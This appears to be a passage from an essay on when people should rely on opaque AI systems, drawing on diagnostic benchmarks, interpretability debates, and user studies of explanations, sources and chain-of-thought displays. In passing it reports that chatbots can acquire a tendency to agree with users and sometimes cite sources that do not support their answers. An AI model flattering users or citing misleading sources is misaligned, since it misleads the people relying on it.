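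ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes a test that used 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records. Doctors and an AI started with limited information about a patient and could ask questions or order tests. One AI system supplied the findings from the record, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one.

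| | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The doctors could consult reference materials for the complex cases. Without those materials, they scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

If these scores carried over to a clinic, overriding the system would improve a generalist's accuracy only if her flagging ratio exceeded about 8.8 on the complex cases and about 4.6 on the emergency cases. On these tasks she is in the novice's position, despite her training. *In Search of Verifiability* raises the question of whether such a superhuman system should work alone.

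The simulation isn't enough to settle that. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, notes that none of the journal cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless condition, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tired patients have a serious disease, and the system identifies it in 83% of them, or about 8. If it also wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 5% of the other 990, or about 50, only about one in seven of its serious diagnoses would be right. The 5% is invented, and these cases can't provide the real figure. The emergency records were more typical, but a score for matching the final diagnosis doesn't give a false alarm rate either.

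The simulation also supplied the facts on request. In one case from the 2025 version, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model without the panel ordered a brain scan on suspicion of antibiotic poisoning and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. In response to MAI-DxO's question about hand sanitiser, the simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a confirming test brought the total to $795. A real patient might have denied it. The study also did not measure the pain and delay that tests cause, or whether patients would have got better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

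Accuracy also varies between medical tasks. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor might reasonably let a model make the final diagnosis once the test results are in, but not choose which conditions to rule out first. MAI-DxO's results suggest that a system built for diagnosis can do better at the earlier stages too.

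### Asking a human expert

The doctors in Microsoft's study could not refer patients to specialists, as they do all the time in practice. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* acknowledges that a generalist might do this with a difficult case. If she suspected cancer, for example, she would form some first ideas and send the patient to an oncologist for advanced tests. EconoTimes notes that the study included no specialist teams, so the 36.1% is a score for individual generalists and not for the care a hospital could provide.

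A layperson has the same choice, and the losses from the earlier example show when it is worth taking. Suppose the 70% user can ask a pharmacist, who is right on 95% of both usual and unusual questions. On a usual question the system is as good as the pharmacist, so asking gains her nothing. On an unusual one, the expected loss is 0.30 × 10, or 3, if she relies on her own answer and 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, if she relies on the pharmacist's. Asking is worthwhile as long as the time and trouble amount to a loss of less than 2.5.

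If she can't tell which questions are unusual, she has to choose one policy for all of them. Asking every time lowers her expected loss from 0.84 to 0.14, so asking is worthwhile only if each visit costs less than 0.70. If a visit costs 1, a user who recognises the unusual questions would ask about one question in five, and her total expected loss would be 0.34, while a user who doesn't recognise them would never ask, and her loss would stay at 0.84. Opacity can therefore keep people from getting expert help, as well as from using the system well, because they don't know when they need that help.

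The expert also has to be better than the system on the question at hand. A generalist who performed as the doctors did on the complex cases would be a poor choice to check MAI-DxO's diagnoses, though she might examine the patient and find something that was missing from the system's input. If she sees the system's answer first, she may also adopt its mistakes, as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study did. A patient who wants a second opinion should probably describe the symptoms before mentioning the chatbot's answer.

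### What relying on a system does to skill

The calculations so far treat the user's accuracy as fixed, but relying on a system may lower it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors carried out without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

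The fall of about a fifth is large for doctors with long experience. But the study was observational, and a change in the patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the fall. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because the AI may have helped the doctors find more growths in the examinations that used it.

Beginners who rely on AI may never learn to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, mostly junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The AI group wasn't reliably faster. Those in the AI group who did well on the quiz tended to have asked the assistant for explanations. Asking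 may have helped them learn, or they may have been keener to learn in the first place. The experiment covered a single short task, so it can't show how large the gap would be after a year on the job.

A person who relies on AI could easily miss a decline in her own skill. Take the expert with 936 right answers out of 1,000, and suppose her accuracy when working alone falls from 90% to 80%. If she still flags the same answers, her total with the system falls only to 912. If she also gets worse at spotting errors, and flags 40% of the wrong answers instead of 60%, her total falls to 896, and she would do better to stop overriding the system. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of a loop in which people who let AI think for them lose the ability to judge how far to trust it.

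Some loss of skill is harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of calculators, which have made people slower at mental arithmetic. A calculator is highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. The researchers worry more about language models, which people use for writing, reasoning and judgement, and which are not yet reliable at all of these. People who get worse at arithmetic can still notice an absurd restaurant bill because they can still reason about it. If their reasoning gets worse, they lose part of their ability to notice errors.

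That argument weakens as models improve. If a system is right 99% of the time and always available, a fall in the user's accuracy from 90% to 80% matters little, since she should rarely override it anyway. The fall matters much more if she handles the cases the system gets wrong. In the example with tenfold losses, an expert who accepts the usual answers and deals with the unusual questions herself has an expected loss of 0.24 per question, which rises to 0.44 if her accuracy falls to 80%. This division of labour is sensible, but it could cause the fall, because it takes away four-fifths of her practice.

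## Whether opacity is in itself a reason to rely less

In these examples, opacity did harm by hiding which questions a system gets wrong. Suppose instead that the woman with the sore back had good evidence that the chatbot is right 97% of the time for people of her age who take the same tablets and have similar kidney function. She could then apply the formula for when to override the chatbot without knowing how it works. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether she would still have a reason to mind its opacity.

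### Judging a process by its results

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that researchers can be justified in believing a computer's results without following the steps that produced them. If they had to check every step, hardly anyone could justifiably believe the results of a large simulation. The argument adapts reliabilism, a theory associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses an espresso machine as an example. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine will probably make the next cup good too, whether or not the drinker knows how it works.

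Doctors already use some treatments without knowing how they work, as they did when they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century. Plausible theories have also misled them. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Some writers therefore think it dangerous to prefer a medical AI system because people can understand it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends interpretable systems, quotes the charge that this preference may be a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque system misses 5 cancers in 100 and an interpretable one misses 8, choosing the interpretable one means missing three more cancers in every 100.

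Durán and Formanek don't rely on past success alone. They list four sources of reliability, the first of which has two parts. They had simulations in mind, and the sources fit language models less well:

| Source of reliability | Simulation of an epidemic | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly | Engineers can check the arithmetic, but nobody has equations for good medical advice |
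| Validation | Scientists compare the results with recorded infections | Experts mark a sample of answers |
| Robustness | Differently built simulations agree | Several models agree, but may have learned from the same text |
| History of use | Past forecasts | Past answers, often from an older version |
| Expert knowledge | Epidemiologists chose the assumptions | Experts can judge the answers but didn't write the rules |

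A simulation's equations matter most when conditions change. They give an epidemiologist some reason to expect the simulation to work for a city she has no data on. A language model's users have to rely much more on test results, which cover only the kinds of question tested.

An impressive test result may justify very little. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using more than 1,850 ID photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal on the basis of his face. On his account, a reliable system has a propensity to be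 right across an appropriate range of cases, and evidence of reliability has to include sound scientific practice as well as a score.

The mix of cases also matters, as in the example of the tired patients. About 40% of the photographs showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. If the network classified 95% of each group correctly, about 93% of its "criminal" labels would be correct in that collection, but only 16% would be correct in a town where one person in 100 is a criminal.

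### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records they scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

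Another system in the project, less accurate than the networks, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because of the rule, they would miss the care that had lowered their risk.

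Suppose 4% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die. A model that puts the asthmatic patients' risk at 4% matches the records, and it does well on the test patients because they come from the same hospitals and had the same care. But if doctors used it to decide to send asthmatic patients home, 16 more of every 100 would die. Correcting the model would probably lower its test score.

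Someone could have found this problem without reading any rules, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and watching the network's estimate fall. Someone who asked what care the patients had received might have predicted it before training. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers could have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but rejected them because they didn't know what else might need repair. Pregnant women may also have received more aggressive care, for instance, in which case a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. A readable model shows such rules even when nobody has thought to check for them.

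Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the records of 14,199 patients. It adds up 56 terms, each a graph that a doctor can inspect, such as risk by age. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and the much harder to read random forests (0.846). The model had also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could delete or redraw that graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same reason.

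Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the usual care. Doctors deciding on treatment need to know how accurately it predicts what happens to patients who go home. The hospital couldn't ethically measure that, because it would have to send asthmatic patients home to see how many died. The reliability view is right that a suitable record can justify belief, but sometimes nobody can obtain one, and then reading the model is one of the few ways to find its mistakes.

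### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants readable models for high-stakes decisions generally. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she also rejects the common compromise of adding a second model to explain an opaque one. If the explanation always matched the opaque model, nobody would need the opaque model, but if it matches only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and the user can't tell which.

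Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules do about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its maker keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if they saw it. She suggests the law might forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

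She argues that such models often exist because of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. A large set of good models is likely to include a simple one, and noise in the data enlarges the set. If two 19-year-olds have identical records and the police later arrest only one of them, no model using only those records can predict both outcomes correctly, so extra complexity can do little to improve accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs that, in specific cases, noisy data tend to allow many nearly equal models, and reports that having many such models is associated with the existence of simple, accurate ones.

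The effect also weakens the evidence from test scores. D'Amour (2021) points out in *Revisiting Rashomon* that models with indistinguishable accuracy on held-out data can process the data in substantially different ways. Two such models could behave quite differently once the patients or the treatments change, and a hospital could not tell from their scores which one to prefer.

Rudin doesn't extend the argument to language models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she separates noisy problems from ones like recognising a chair in a photograph, where the right label isn't a matter of chance. She puts language in the second group, where very complex networks dominate. For photographs, her colleagues have built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of earlier pictures, about as accurately as ordinary networks do. In AIhub's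 *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she says researchers don't yet know what interpretability would mean for language models.

Rudin's argument requires both noise and a simple model that can closely imitate the complex one. Language may seem noisy, since a sentence can continue in many ways, but no page of rules comes close to answering whatever medical question a person might type.

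Her proposal still applies to many tasks that people might give to a language model. A bank could have a chatbot score loan applicants, but a short scorecard might do as well, and under Rudin's rule the bank would have to check whether it does. Anyone who wants to know whether ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril can look it up in a published list of drug interactions and trace the answer to its source. Rudin accepts opaque models where errors matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines an organ on a scan.

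In 2018 she wrote that she had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, now looks like a possible example, because it asked about hand sanitiser, a question no scorecard would have included. If readable alternatives do much worse, a hospital has to weigh the extra errors they make against the errors that reading them would reveal.

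Some buyers give up accuracy for a model they can understand. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), an IBM researcher recalls offering an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the rules, even though every percentage point mattered to it. That choice could have been a mistake, or it could have helped the company. In the earlier example, knowing which questions were unusual improved accuracy by four percentage points, so a readable model that was two points less accurate could still leave its users better off.

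### Whether human minds are any clearer

Doctors and judges can't fully explain their decisions either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill states their argument as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

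The study of shoppers who chose among identical stockings by position supports the first premise. So does the research Young (2022) describes, in which psychologists argue that people wrongly believe they understand human decision-makers. Hill disputes the second premise, arguing that two things can be equally opaque in different ways and that the difference may be what worries people. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) also reject the parity argument in *Algorithmic and human decision making* and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

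At least three differences could justify a higher standard. The first is that people have long experience of how human abilities go together. A doctor who can explain what lisinopril does will almost certainly recognize the danger if a patient taking it mentions that she is pregnant, and patients can count on that without knowing anything about the doctor's brain. Nobody has comparable experience of language models, whose strengths and weaknesses combine in unfamiliar ways.

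A chatbot's errors are also distributed differently from doctors' errors. Suppose each doctor in a city gives bad advice to a different 1% of patients, while a chatbot gives bad advice to the 1% of patients with a certain combination of illnesses. A patient who gets bad advice from one doctor will nearly always get good advice from the next, but a patient with that combination of illnesses will get the same bad advice wherever people use the chatbot.

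The third difference is what happens after someone gives a reason. A doctor who tells a colleague that she never recommends ibuprofen without asking about kidney disease has committed herself to a rule, and the colleague can hold her to it. A chatbot that writes the same sentence may follow the rule for the rest of the conversation, but the sentence doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't affect the answer the next user gets.

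The parity argument is a good reply to anyone who rejects an AI system merely because nobody can explain it, but accepts worse judgements from people whose reasoning is equally hard to explain. It doesn't show that we should accept the same evidence in both cases. Models are much easier to test than doctors, so it is fair to expect more testing of them.

### What a novice can go by

People often depend on others whose reasoning they can't follow. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment alone. He argued that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it, if one has good reason to think that others have that evidence.

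In Hardwig's physics experiment, somebody understood each part of the work, but no one can understand how an opaque AI model does its part. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that such models challenge the widely accepted account of trust among scientists. Duede (2022) considers whether to treat AI systems as scientific instruments or as experts, but neither comparison fits well. People trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build it, and nobody has comparable laws for the content of a chatbot's answers.

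Goldman, whose reliabilism Durán and Formanek adapted, also asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. His *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use. Suppose one chatbot tells the woman to avoid ibuprofen and another tells her a few days of it would be fine.

Comparing the two chatbots' arguments would give her almost no useful evidence unless she can check the claims themselves. Goldman thought that a novice who can't assess an argument's content may still notice which expert answers objections better. But either chatbot could reply fluently to almost any objection, and might change sides if she pressed it.

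She could ask more chatbots and go with the majority. Goldman warned that agreement adds nothing if the others only repeat what one person says, as a guru's disciples do. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be right 99% of the time when they agree. If half of each model's mistakes are ones the other also makes, the figure is 94%, and if they make all the same mistakes, it is still 90%. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so they probably share many errors. Agreement among repeated answers from one chatbot is even weaker evidence. Disagreement between two models is more informative, because at least one must be wrong.

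Credentials may be weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a person's. A model can pass a medical exam, but the exam tests only a sample of what a doctor needs to know. Examiners assume that a student who answers 200 questions well has learned the rest in the usual way, and a model may not have. Benchmark scores have the same weakness, as Epoch AI found when two models with similar scores did work of quite different quality. Appraisals by independent experts can still help a user judge a model, provided that the experts tested it on questions like hers.

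Goldman's fourth kind of evidence is about interests and biases, such as a drug company's payments to a researcher. The woman can find out which company runs a chatbot and how it makes money. But training can also give a chatbot biases, such as a tendency to agree with users, that no declaration of interests would list.

The last is the track record, which Goldman thought novices could sometimes judge for themselves. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Of these kinds of evidence, this one applies best to models, since researchers can test a model on far more cases than any doctor sees. But the woman can't collect the record herself, because she rarely learns whether medical advice was good. She has to rely on other people's tests, and the company may have replaced the model since they ran them.

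A novice choosing between models therefore gets little of the evidence she would get from listening to two human experts argue. Most of her remaining evidence comes from outside the conversation, from test results and independent appraisals.

### Owing someone a reason

So far the woman has wanted only a true answer, but a judge who keeps someone in jail also owes him reasons. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that a model's reliability can't justify using it when the decision needs a moral justification, and that organisations must then surround its outputs with robust human processes.

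A defendant who hears only that a program is usually right can't contest its result, even if a clerk mistyped his age. If the court used Rudin's three rules, he could object that he has two earlier offences, not four. The rules would also help the judge. COMPAS scores don't reflect how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already reflects the charge's seriousness will leave it out of her own reasoning, so it won't count at all.

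Opacity doesn't always prevent people from giving reasons. A pharmacist who has checked a chatbot's argument against ibuprofen can give it to the patient as her own reason. But a risk score of 7 out of 10 comes with no argument to check, and the only reasons for it are in the workings of the program. Opacity therefore matters more when a system gives only a score or a verdict than when it gives an argument that someone can check.

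### Answers without understanding

Scientists often want to know why something is true as well as whether it is true. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and Beisbart considers it fair to say that its record justifies believing its next prediction will be true or an excellent approximation. A chemist who needs a protein's shape to design a drug may need nothing more, but a biologist who wants to know why the protein folds that way may still have most of her work to do, even if every prediction is right.

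Some physics researchers worry about getting solutions that no human can follow. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects this fairly soon and calls it the "dystopia of future science". Krenn finds this prospect unacceptable because he thinks the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Physicists could use such a solution to build things, but greater accuracy wouldn't make up for their lack of understanding. Krenn hopes that other tools, perhaps also using AI, could break the solutions into pieces people can manage.

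Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that had surpassed human players. The grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts and practised on them as puzzles, without any verbal explanation. Their performance improved, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely. Kim draws on the educational theory that people learn best from material just beyond what they can do alone. The grandmasters were close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from its moves, but a beginner looking at the same positions would probably see only that the program had won.

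## What helps users who cannot check the answers

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero because they were experts. The woman with the sore back knows far less about medicine than a pharmacist, so she needs help that doesn't depend on expertise. Researchers have tried explanations, links to sources, displays of uncertainty, warnings and training. Many of these change how much people trust AI, but accepting more or fewer answers overall doesn't make someone better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A remedy improves appropriate reliance only if it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

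### Showing people the model's workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. The model multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, including $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price.

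Researchers invented an apartment that a pricing model would get wrong. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Participants who could see the calculation had the information to spot this mistake, but they corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average, found the same result. On ordinary apartments, seeing how a simple two-feature model worked didn't make people follow it more closely, although they would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

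The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the fourth experiment they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, and showing the model's workings then did essentially no harm. Telling laypeople that a case is unusual may therefore help them more than a full view of the model. The same information raised accuracy by four points in the earlier example of usual and unusual questions.

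### Explaining each answer

Researchers in early studies often credited AI explanations with improving people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

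Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered law school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the admission questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For admission questions, it was a short argument based on a test preparation book.

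On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also had an explanation. Explanations didn't reliably improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews didn't show this pattern, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes without help.

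Explanations can help users more when they make mistakes easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 731 people across five studies to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

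In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, highlighting the route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are tedious to solve by hand, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the route was highlighted. Writing the route out instead ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation, presumably because it was so much work to follow. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. In another study, raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze made people accept fewer wrong exits.

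Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation helps if checking it is much easier than doing the task. That is less likely with a chatbot, because its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer, and a wrong answer may not contain an error as obvious as a maze route that goes through a wall. A layperson can easily check "Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril" against a leaflet, but would find it much harder to check "Your symptoms suggest a muscle strain."

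### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources on the kind of question people ask chatbots. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's replies gave an answer either alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

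| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources helped, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

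Many people benefited little from the sources, because 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, people who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. That difference can't all be attributed to the sources, since people who open them may be more careful anyway. The researchers had also made sure that the sources were real and relevant. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their answers, and such citations could make a wrong answer more convincing.

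Sources alone are not always the best choice. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, I calculate that they would answer correctly 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. They would be right 90% of the time if they accepted every answer. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but not nearly enough to justify overruling an accurate model as often as they did.

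Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Software that highlighted contradictions might help, since finding this one only requires dividing one population by the other.

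Another experiment shows why trust is a poor measure of success. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in a model's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly. Some participants had little time to edit the model's text, which may have kept them from acting on their doubts.

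### Reading the chain of thought

Users can now often read a model's reasoning, or at least a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. High school graduates were given questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam and answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted can be calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

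| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full chain of thought judged just as many answers correctly as people who read arguments for and against. The chain of thought mainly helped people accept right answers, while the two-sided arguments also helped them reject wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The groups were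 also so small that several of the differences could be due to chance.

Whether the full chain of thought or the two-sided arguments work better depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, readers of the full chain of thought would judge 73% of answers correctly and readers of the two-sided arguments 66%. If the model was wrong more often than right, the two-sided arguments would work better. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show summaries, which produced the smallest improvement.

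People also don't necessarily prefer the format that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 participants compared six layouts of a model's reasoning, some with a single planted error. They preferred layouts that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in a plain chain of thought. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often when using the layouts they preferred. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who missed a planted error often still reported high trust, and that their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the model's verdict than on the quality of its reasoning.

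In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the best result for explanations. They gave 80 people law school admission questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that 60% of its answers were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5%, higher than the model's own 60%. They accepted 89% of its right answers, up from 63%, and corrected 48% of its wrong ones, up from 28%. Expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study raised the score only to 55.5%.

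In the same researchers' experiment with visual puzzles, a model's explanations did not reliably help people more than its answers alone, and people who saw the explanations corrected only 16% of its mistakes. This may be because a reader can check a verbal argument against the wording of a law question, whereas checking a description of a visual pattern takes about as much work as solving the puzzle. That would fit the maze results, but each group had only 20 people, so the large gain on the law questions needs confirming.

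### Showing how sure the model is

If a display shows a reliable 70% chance that an answer is right, a user knows that about three in ten such answers are wrong, but not which ones. She should still accept them all unless she has an alternative that is right more than 70% of the time. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. For the woman with the sore back, such a display would help mainly by prompting her to call the pharmacist.

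Experiments that showed people the AI's uncertainty have had mixed results. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, more than people who saw explanations, but the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. On the law questions, people who saw probabilities scored 47%, no better than those who saw only the answers. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so those experiments can't show how much the display contributed.

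Using the AI's probabilities to choose between its answer and the person's may be more effective than showing them to the person. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. The same people achieved 60.5% when they decided for themselves. The researchers devised this rule after the experiment, so it needs a fresh test, and it works only if the AI's probabilities are lower when it is wrong.

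Displays of probability take little time to read, and people don't necessarily dislike them. Participants rated them clearer than a model's explanations on the visual puzzles (4.4 out of 5, against 3.5) but less clear on the law questions (3.7 against 4.4).

### Making people think first

An interface can also make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

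People in the last three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also accepted fewer right ones, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who are probably not the users who most need help. A 30-second wait would also add up to ten minutes a day for someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions daily.

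The apartment experiments offer some support for having users answer first. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate a price before seeing the model's prediction, those who could see how the model worked corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. But users need some idea of the answer for this to help. The woman with the sore back could only guess whether ibuprofen is safe with her tablets, and a guess wouldn't help her judge the reply.

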